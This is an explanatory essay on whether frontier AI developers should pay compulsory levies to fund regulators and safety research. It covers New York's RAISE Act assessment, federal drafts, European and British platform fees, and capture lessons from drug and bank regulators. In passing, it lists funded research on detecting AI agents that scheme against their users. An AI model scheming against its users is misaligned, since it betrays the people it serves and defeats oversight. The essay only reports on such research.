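# Should frontier AI firms pay levies to fund safety research and regulators?

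## Kinds of levy and where they are already law

A levy on frontier AI developers is a compulsory charge on the few companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters want the money to fund the public bodies that oversee these companies and safety research that the companies do not control. The banking, medicines and nuclear power industries have long paid for their own supervision, but the practice is only beginning in AI. New York's charge takes effect on 1 January 2027, and two 2026 texts from members of the US House of Representatives contain federal versions.

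Levies differ in who pays, where the money goes, and the charge base, which is the quantity used to calculate each bill (such as revenue, profit or number of users). Four arrangements come up in the debate about AI.

Cost-recovery charges raise only what a regulator spends. Some are user fees, which pay for a particular service such as reviewing an application. Others are assessments, which divide the regulator's running costs among the firms it oversees, whether or not they request a service. Drug regulators depend heavily on user fees, and bank supervisors on assessments.

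An earmarked research levy raises money for a purpose fixed by law, and the amount need not match any regulator's costs. Britain has had one for gambling since April 2025. Licensed operators pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross yield (roughly, stakes minus winnings), and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research. Under an equivalent levy for AI, developers would pay for safety research without choosing the researchers.

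The revenue from a general tax on AI goes to the treasury and can be spent on any public purpose. Such taxes include those on windfall profits and on the text and data that models process. A legislature could spend the revenue on an AI regulator, but the tax would not require it to.

Finally, a law can require each developer to hire an outside auditor. The developer pays a private firm it chooses, at a price they negotiate, so the state collects no money. This requirement is relevant here because legislators have used it to do some of the work that a levy-funded regulator might otherwise do.

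### New York's assessment

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes an assessment on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

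Under section 1428(4) the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, assesses these developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. Section 1428(1) supplies the force. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. (The same law also uses "assessment" for a developer's own review of catastrophic risk, which has nothing to do with the bill.)

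The financial penalties are lighter than that bar suggests. A developer that fails to file its statement, or to correct false information in it, faces $1,000 a day. If a developer misses a payment, the state can, after notice and a hearing, charge it "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the unpaid bill itself or the same sum again on top of it. The attorney general's larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to listed failures, which do not include non-payment.

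Two features of New York's charge affect how good a model it is. First, large developers pay for handling all critical safety incident reports, including those that smaller frontier developers must file and those that members of the public may file. This modestly subsidises their smaller competitors. Second, the money pays for administration. The office must produce an annual report from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law, but the RAISE Act gives it no programme of research grants. The charge therefore funds a regulator but not safety research.

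The new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), sits inside the Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, became public only on 21 September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general, Letitia James, is recruiting for a separate enforcement unit. It is unclear whether developers will pay for that unit too, since the statute has the department bill them for "administering" the law and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general.

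The RAISE Act sets no budget for DIGIT, no cap on the amounts billed and no billing schedule, but it authorises the office to write rules. The New York Department of Financial Services has plenty of experience with assessments. By its own account, it oversees more than 3,000 financial institutions and is funded entirely by assessments, with no money from the state's General Fund.

The department's rule for cryptocurrency firms is the most likely template. When New York created its licence for these firms in 2015, the regulation did not provide for assessments. The department added them later. According to the trade publication Dodd Frank Update, licensed firms now receive four quarterly estimated bills each fiscal year, then a final bill that corrects for actual expenses. New York's fiscal year runs from April to March. If DIGIT copied this timetable, its first billing period would last three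 months, and its first full year of bills would begin in April 2027.

The harder problem is that the statute does not define "pro rata", and much depends on the definition. Suppose DIGIT costs $10 million a year and five companies qualify, with combined revenue of $500 billion.

| Hypothetical firm | Annual revenue | Bill in equal shares | Bill by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $2 million | $6 million |
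| B | $100 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
| C | $60 billion | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| D | $39 billion | $2 million | $780,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $2 million | $20,000 |

Firm E's bill is a hundred times larger under equal shares than under shares by revenue. The choice changes firm A's bill by $4 million a year, which a company of that size would hardly notice. Equal shares also make the bill jump at the threshold. A developer with revenue of $499 million pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays $2 million, or 0.4% of its revenue. On the cryptocurrency timetable, each firm would receive four estimated bills of $500,000 under equal shares. If the office then turned out to have spent $11 million, each firm would owe another $200,000 in the final correction.

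The $500 million threshold applies to the gross revenue of the whole corporate group. If the department used the same figure to divide the costs, a conglomerate with a large advertising or retail business would pay most of the bill even if its AI operation were the smallest of the five. The department could instead use AI revenue alone, the number of frontier models each firm runs, or the computing power behind them. None of these choices would strain the largest developers for an office of this size, but they would matter more if the budget grew to the scale of a national regulator.

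### California's abandoned fee

California came close to adopting a similar charge two years earlier. SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on frontier models, originally proposed a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. The division would have charged fees, including one for submitting a safety certification, set to cover its reasonable costs and no more. The fees would have gone into a dedicated fund, which the division could spend only with an appropriation from the legislature.

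Amendments in August 2024 removed the division that the fees were meant to support. The amended bill required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as New York's law does. SB 53 does not charge developers, so the ordinary state budget covers the cost of receiving and reading those reports.

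### Federal proposals and the duty to hire an auditor

Both federal texts come from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, but they differ sharply on money. The earlier one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft from June 2026 that also names Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body for testing AI and developing standards. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

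In addition to that sum, the draft lets CAISI's director charge fees to large frontier developers and to independent verification organizations, the licensed private bodies that would check developers' safety claims. The director would have to set the fees by regulation, at levels that only recover the Center's costs. The proceeds would go into a separate Treasury account that the director could spend without a further vote of Congress, whereas California's 2024 proposal kept the legislature in control of the money. A regulator with such an account can keep working through a budget dispute, but elected representatives lose one way to correct the regulator.

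The fee power is also unusually wide, covering the cost of all 27 of the Center's duties. These include research into the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, evaluations of foreign competitors' systems, and a list of high-priority occupations for training. Of the American texts described here, the draft comes closest to making developers pay for safety research, although government staff would direct that research and outside scientists would have no guaranteed share. A developer could fairly object to paying for the list of occupations, which has little to do with the risks its models create. The draft also has no rule for offsetting fees against appropriations. If Congress authorised the $100 million but never supplied it, the director could try to recover the entire cost from fees. The provision would expire three years after enactment.

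Seven weeks later, Obernolte's next text cut the fee to almost nothing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and requires large frontier developers to register with that official each year. As in New York, a developer may not operate a frontier model unless it has registered and paid. But the fee only has to cover the cost of administering registration. It does not cover licensing verification organizations, writing rules or reviewing incident reports, so taxpayers would pay most of the new office's costs. A developer that fails to pay on time faces a penalty of $10,000 a day.

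The federal bill also uses a different test for who pays. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with annual revenue of $400 million and development spending of $3 billion would owe the federal fee but not New York's assessment. Spending is arguably the better test, since a company can train a dangerous model well before it earns much revenue.

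Most of the oversight in the FRONTIER Act comes from auditors hired by the developers. Every large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months must also hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits.

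These conditions remove the most blatant conflicts of interest but not the commercial one, because the developer still decides whom to hire and whether to renew the contract. Proposals to pay evaluators from pooled funds are meant to address this conflict. The bill's drafters evidently saw the problem, because the bill would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to report every year on how independent the verification organizations are.

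If the bill passed, it could also undo New York's assessment. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the RAISE Act, SB 53 and SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 is aimed at. The auditing clause mentions requirements to register as a condition of developing or releasing a model, but it does not mention state fees.

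New York could argue that a charge for administrative costs is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, and perhaps that existing obligations are not "new". Winning that argument would probably gain the state very little, because the assessment recovers the cost of administering the RAISE Act's obligations, and few costs would remain if New York could no longer enforce them. The bill's exceptions do not help either. They protect general laws, rules for users of AI, rules for the protection of minors and state procurement, and a charge on frontier developers is none of these. Separately, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Spangler noted.

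### Platform fees in Europe and Britain

Regulators of online platforms have already had to settle what New York leaves open, and the European Union's experience is a warning about both what the charge is based on and the procedure. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay the European Commission a fee for the cost of supervising them. Each company's share rises with its number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

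Net income is a poor basis for charging AI companies. Under the European formula, a company that makes a loss has a fee ceiling of zero and owes nothing, however many users it has. Suppose an AI developer took in $60 billion in a year, but a large accounting charge on its debt turned its profit into a net loss. It would owe nothing under that formula, while a 0.05% levy on revenue would raise $30 million. The accounting charge would eliminate the fee even though it has no bearing on how much work the company's models create for a regulator.

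Meta complained that loss-making platforms paid nothing, leaving the others to cover a disproportionate share of the total. Meta and TikTok both challenged their 2023 fees before the EU's General Court, and on 10 September 2025 they won on a narrower point. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions that imposed the fees. The court held that the method was an essential element of the charge and that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The judges did not question the duty to pay, and they kept the fees in force for up to twelve months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

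American administrative law is different, but the case suggests a precaution for New York. DIGIT could define "pro rata" in a published regulation before it sends the first bills, which would make it harder for developers to challenge them over the term's meaning.

Britain bases its online safety levy on company revenue. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recovers the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act 2023 from companies whose qualifying worldwide revenue is £250 million or more, but exempts those that earn less than £10 million from the United Kingdom. Contributions rise with revenue, and making a loss does not reduce them. The first charging year is 2026–27.

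Qualifying revenue is also narrower than group revenue, because it includes only what a company earns from the services that the Act regulates. This definition is a workable answer to the conglomerate problem in New York, though it would lead to some disputes over accounting. A similar formula would count what Google earns from its Gemini models and leave out most of its advertising business.

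## The case for making developers pay

Supporters of a levy on AI developers make four arguments for it. Few people accept all four, and the arguments justify different kinds of charge.

The simplest argument for making developers pay is that whoever creates a risk should fund its monitoring. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should pay for outside checks because they create the risks of their products and profit from the sales. Drawing on the legal economist Steven Shavell, it adds that a company engaged in a risky activity knows more about the danger than outsiders do, but may still do too little to understand or reduce it. As a precedent, it cites the American drug industry, which has paid fees towards the government's review of new medicines since 1992.

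Kalkar and colleagues are too optimistic in also expecting such fees to spare end users, because developers can raise their prices to cover a fee. Customers' share of the cost will depend on how hard developers compete. Even so, the makers and users of AI would bear the cost instead of taxpayers in general, which is most of what the argument requires.

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a non-profit that works on security risks from advanced AI, proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) into an independent agency led by commissioners. The agency would license training runs above 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold, as well as large data centres and some applications. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for it, as they do at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). ControlAI says fees would align incentives and make the regulator act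 promptly, but does not explain how. A company that cannot train a model without a licence does have good reason to want a well-staffed licensing office. The proposal includes no budget or fee schedule.

The economic argument for a research levy is that developers are likely to spend too little on safety research, even if they behave responsibly, because much of the benefit goes to others. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that ideas and algorithms spread easily to rivals, while the firm that develops them bears the whole cost in advance. Suppose a new monitoring technique costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $30 million in expected losses. No firm would develop it alone, since it would lose $70 million. A levy of $20 million on each firm would cover the cost and leave each $10 million better off, before counting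 any benefit to the public.

Trout argues that firms neglect the prevention of rare catastrophes because it wins them few customers. He thinks competition already rewards some other safety work, such as stopping chatbots from inventing facts, because customers dislike it when they do. As evidence of neglect, he cites rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is weaker than the theory, because the survey records opinion and the team belonged to one firm.

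Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, supports public research grants but mainly argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual insurer that the developers own. The mutual would fund safety research on its members' behalf, so part of each premium would work like a research levy. A public levy could also fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on developers' existing products, which Trout concedes insurers would not do.

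The case for independent evaluation is that developers should not control how their evaluators are paid. Developers now largely decide who examines their models and on what terms. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator working by invitation may be limited in what it can report, while one paid by the developer has a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that failed to get a top rating for a bundle of mortgages from one credit-rating agency could try another. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their offices with access similar to an employee's, but disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

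Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, tries to address this conflict in its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Developers would pay private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer. But ARI sees no healthy market of verifiers yet, and one may never develop. Government examiners would do all the work at first, and the blueprint asks only for "dedicated funding" for them, without saying whether developers or taxpayers would provide it.

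Finally, a permanent levy could give oversight a steadier income than gifts or yearly budgets. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay in advance and the fund to keep a reserve. They contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and tops it up periodically, so the board still depends on the company's goodwill. A levy is steadier, though legislators can repeal it or let it lapse. The fee power in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, for example, would last three years.

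Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, a prospective payer, accepts much of this argument. In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed an American standards body for frontier models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. He expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need top researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests, but he does not say whether contributions would be compulsory. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report from three days later that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same template. Claims Journal (2026) reported that month that it was unclear how the administration would fund its version.

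### How large the funding gap is

Supporters of more safety funding often compare spending on safety with spending on building AI. The gap is very large, but the available estimates are rough and count different things.

The newest figures cover philanthropy alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, lists grants totaling about $550 million in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Many entries are best guesses, some money appears twice, and the grants pay for training and events as well as research. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017.

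*Safety Spending at Scale*, a partly machine-written wiki from EA Crux Project, gives the only full breakdown of other kinds of spending, but the breakdown is weak.

| Spending on AI safety | Source | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | *AI safety funder bulletin* | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |
| Philanthropy | EA Crux Project | $150–250 million | no estimate |
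| Developers' in-house work | EA Crux Project | $400–700 million | no estimate |
| Government | EA Crux Project | $100–200 million | no estimate |
| Universities | EA Crux Project | $50–100 million | no estimate |

The wiki's figure for philanthropy is less than half the bulletin's. The wiki's figure for government funding is also doubtful, since *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Using the bulletin's figure for philanthropy and the wiki's for everything else gives a total of $1.1 billion to $1.55 billion for 2025.

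The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. The wiki puts investment in AI capabilities at more than $100 billion a year, which would be at least 65 times the combined safety total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If philanthropy reaches $1.8 billion in 2026 and the other categories stay at their 2025 levels, safety spending will be about 0.25% of that amount. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the $1 trillion pays for data centres and chips that mostly serve companies other than the leading developers.

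The small number of donors is a better argument for a levy than the lopsided ratio or a shortage of money. The ratio does not show how much safety research the world needs, and the rapid growth in giving weakens the claim that the field is short of money. But Coefficient Giving alone accounts for more than half of the philanthropy expected in 2026, and apart from the new OpenAI Foundation, the large donors have been in the field for years. If Coefficient changed its priorities, most of the growth since 2025 could disappear.

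### The call for one third

The best-known target for safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper had 25 authors, according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Dawn Song, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

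According to the publisher's press release, in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the paper calls for major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their own AI research and development budgets to assessing and reducing risks. This is not a levy, although people sometimes cite the paper in support of one. A developer with a $10 billion research budget would spend at least $3.3 billion on safety, more than all the philanthropy expected in 2026, but it would still choose the projects and employ the researchers.

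OpenAI had already made a smaller promise of this kind. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team responsible the following year. Hassabis's 2026 framework would encourage developers to provide "sufficient resourcing" for safety research, but sets no figure.

More recent proposals would have developers reserve minimum shares of their computing power ("compute") instead of paying money. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should give up the compute that goes to safety. In his baseline, a laboratory uses 50% of its compute to build more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

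Taking the extra safety compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives researchers more time to learn how to make each generation of models safe, but it prolongs exposure to the current generation and postpones the benefits of better ones. Gan finds that capability research is the better source once it uses more than about 64% of compute. One laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the safety compute there should come from capability research. The result is a guide to the trade-off rather than a forecast, because it depends on assumed risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed in the main scenario.

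A cash levy would let the developer choose how to cover it, such as by cutting research or raising prices. A compute quota could specify where the safety share comes from, and it would grow with the industry. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a 5% share would provide twice as much compute after half a year, while a levy fixed in dollars would soon fall behind. But a quota leaves safety work inside the company, so it helps with underinvestment without making the work more independent.

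### The AI Safety Fund

Developers have also funded outside researchers voluntarily. The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and totals $12 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and four of its members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) contributed to the fund alongside the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The report does not break down the total by contributor, so the companies' share could be well below $12 million.

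At first a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund and awarded the grants. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. One of them, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. The fund supported work only on models that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024). That rule excluded unreleased models, which outside researchers have the most trouble examining.

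Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's board consists of executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the developers now govern the organisation that manages grants to study their products. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on biological threats, cybersecurity and detecting AI agents that scheme against their users. Several of these could produce results that the donors would not welcome, so there is no sign that the Forum funded only topics that suited them.

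The fund's weakness is that it is small and awards grants irregularly. Researchers who applied in late 2024 waited about a year for the awards. After two rounds, at most $2.8 million remains, before administrative costs. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page listed no new round and said the remaining money was reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems.

### A compulsory fund for evaluators

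Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that developers would have to pay into but could not control. All four have ties to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they are proposing a source of income for their own field, but their design is the most detailed available.

A law would require developers to pay in advance and would be enforced against those that did not. A ring-fenced administrator under the body that licenses evaluators would collect the money. It would have its own governance, and neither developers nor evaluators could take part in it. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the American audit regulator. Fees would rise with the expected work, which depends partly on how complex the models are and how often they change.

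The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

1. routine evaluations;
2. a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block;
3. grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators;
4. public reporting of combined results;
5. administration and oversight.

Suppose a developer needs an evaluation of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Qualified evaluators would submit plans, and a committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would judge their expertise and security before comparing prices. If several qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. The developer could object that the chosen evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it could not choose a replacement itself. The administrator would pay the evaluator for reaching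 agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence, and the amount would not depend on whether the verdict was favourable or how many faults the evaluator found.

This arrangement breaks the commercial link that the FRONTIER Act leaves between developers and their auditors. It also goes further than ARI's blueprint, which would route payments through a fund but let developers choose at least one of their verifiers. But competitive bidding takes time, and Kalkar and colleagues complain that developers already give evaluators too little time before a release. Rotating among evaluators approved in advance would be faster. Kalkar and colleagues also do not estimate the total cost. The fund would pay mainly for evaluation and support research only through the methods account, so it would do little about broader underinvestment in safety research.

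### Whether more money would help

Money may not be what safety research and oversight lack most. In a July 2026 forum post, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) warns of a possible "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well. Kalkar and colleagues describe a young profession without settled training or validated methods. Hassabis answers that money buys talent and compute. That is partly true, since a well-funded body can match industry salaries, but experienced evaluators take time to train. The AI Safety Fund's second round drew over 100 proposals for 11 grants, which suggests some unused capacity, though nobody outside the fund knows how many of the rejected proposals deserved support. A levy that started small and grew over several years would waste less money.

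Lack of access is harder to fix than lack of money, because a developer can refuse to let even well-funded evaluators test an unreleased model. A law that imposes a levy would also need to give evaluators a right of access, or the money would mostly pay for studying models already on the market.

Relabelling is a more serious problem for spending targets than for levies. A developer told to spend a third of its budget on safety could count work it would have done anyway, such as making a chatbot more reliable. Trout notes that safety work is hard to separate from product improvements, and Gan notes that genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Inspectors can measure a company's compute use far more easily than they can tell what its research is for. Even outside studies rely on crude methods. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (2026), for example, used a language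 model to sort publications by their titles. A levy on revenue avoids the problem because the bill does not depend on what the developer calls its research, unless legislators let developers deduct their own safety spending.

The remaining worry is that developers and donors will give less once a levy exists. The AI Safety Fund is so small that losing it would hardly matter, but larger sums are also at risk. According to the bulletin's forecast, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will provide about $250 million in 2026, and developers' in-house safety work costs more than that. If a levy raised $500 million and developers cut $200 million from their in-house work in response, total spending would rise by only $300 million, and the cuts would fall on the researchers with the best access to the models. A legislature could set a minimum for in-house spending,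 but it would then have to define safety research after all.

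## The objection that fee funding makes regulators dependent on firms

The main objection to fee funding is that it invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Fees could cause this in three ways. Firms that pay for a regulator can bargain over what it must deliver in return. A regulator with only a few payers may go easy on one of them for fear of losing that firm's money. And fees that established firms can easily afford can keep newcomers out of the market. American drug, bank and nuclear regulators have faced these problems for decades.

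### Drug companies and review deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the FDA commits to reviewing their applications within set times. The authority to charge these fees lasts five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that lists the FDA's targets for the next period.

In fiscal year 2025, fees from drug companies covered 77% of what the FDA spent on reviewing drugs ($1.36 billion of $1.76 billion), according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In 2008 they covered about half.

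The design of the FDA's drug fees limits the influence any one company can buy. A fifth of the planned revenue comes from fees on new applications and the rest from annual fees on approved drugs, and the FDA pools the money. A statutory formula sets the total, so if the FDA approves more drugs, the annual fee per drug falls. The agency therefore has little to gain financially from approving a doubtful drug.

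The law also requires the FDA to keep spending public money on reviews, at least as much as it spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The trade association BIO (2026) says that fees therefore add to what Congress provides, and that they don't change safety standards. But in 2025 the required minimum was only $288 million, about 16% of the total, so Congress could let the industry's share rise well above 77%.

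The current authority expires in September 2027, and the talks over its renewal show how much access fee-paying firms have. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, counted 127 negotiating sessions. The FDA's published minutes show the two sides revising the wording of the draft letter together. Patient and consumer groups met the agency separately and far less often. Their seventh consultation, on 20 May 2026, was a half-hour online meeting at which officials confirmed that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA, 2026).

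The FDA published the proposed letter in August and took public comments until 16 October. It must send the package to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. Congress can change the package, but legislators have a strong reason not to, because the FDA can no longer collect the fees if no law passes by the end of September 2027.

Payers have used these talks to change the charges as well as the targets. The FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that run their first human trials abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that by April 2026 this had become a $2 million discount for running them in the United States. But the industry did not get everything it wanted. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the package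 would also narrow some exemptions for rare-disease drugs. It would pay for an outside study of how to avoid unnecessary rejections and missed deadlines, and for continued monitoring of drugs already on sale.

Whether the deadlines have harmed patients is disputed. In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with other approved drugs. It found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later caused serious safety problems, against 3% of the others. The FDA then pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter conceded some of them, said the agency's own records had errors too, and issued new figures covering 1993 to 2005. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 near-deadline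 drugs were later withdrawn or given the most severe type of warning, against 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 had been misclassified, the near-deadline rate would fall to 11%. It is also hard to tell whether rushed reviews caused the difference, because a drug with ambiguous trial results is likely to take longer to review and may be riskier anyway.

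Faster approval also saves lives. Using data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The paper calls the second figure an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the fee law caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But the figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings, which were part of Carpenter's evidence.

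Neither study isolates the effect of industry funding. Reviewers would face the same deadline pressure if taxpayers paid their salaries, and hiring more reviewers with tax money would also have shortened the queue. The fees mattered politically because they gave companies a role in setting the deadlines.

A levy on AI developers does not have to come with deadlines, and New York's assessment has none. The pressure would be much greater under a licensing system such as ControlAI's, because a company racing a rival to release a model would care far more about a promised decision date than about the fee.

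### Banks that could choose their supervisor

The danger of relying on a few large payers is clearest in banking. American banks can choose between a national and a state charter, which determines who supervises them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is the only federal banking agency funded almost entirely by fees from the companies it examines, according to American Banker's *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, argues that this gives the OCC a financial interest in attracting banks, and that the OCC has undercut stricter state rules to do so.

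The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, had the same incentive, and its fee income was more concentrated. Its largest bank, Washington Mutual, had $300 billion in assets and supplied 12–15% of the agency's budget, as Senator Carl Levin told a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee in 2010. Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 "serious deficiencies" at the bank. The agency began no formal enforcement proceedings and resisted when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the bank's secondary regulator, tried to step in. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008. The Senate inquiry blamed the agency's dependence on fees, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*.

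The OTS also competed for banks. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, left the OCC for the OTS in 2007. Henderson and Tung (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, call this competition "a race to the bottom" and propose assigning banks to regulators by auction instead. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 but left banks free to choose between national and state charters.

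One failed agency cannot show how much of the leniency came from fees. The Federal Reserve does not depend on bank fees, and it also did too little about reckless mortgage lending. Better evidence on leniency comes from state-chartered banks, which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that state supervisors were more lenient, and that their leniency predicted which banks would later get into severe distress. The research found no support for corruption, including the lure of later banking jobs, as the explanation, and pointed to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. If thin resources make supervisors lenient, a levy that pays for more examiners could make them stricter.

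AI regulators would have far fewer payers than the OTS had. In the earlier example of five developers dividing a $10 million bill by revenue, the largest would pay 60%, at least four times Washington Mutual's share. But under a cost-recovery assessment, the regulator would lose no income if the largest developer withdrew, because the other four would still owe $10 million between them. The second-largest developer's bill would rise from $2 million to $5 million, and the remaining payers would have more reason to lobby for a smaller budget.

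Leaving is also harder for an AI developer than it was for a savings bank. A developer would have to give up its New York customers to escape the state's assessment, because moving its headquarters would not be enough.

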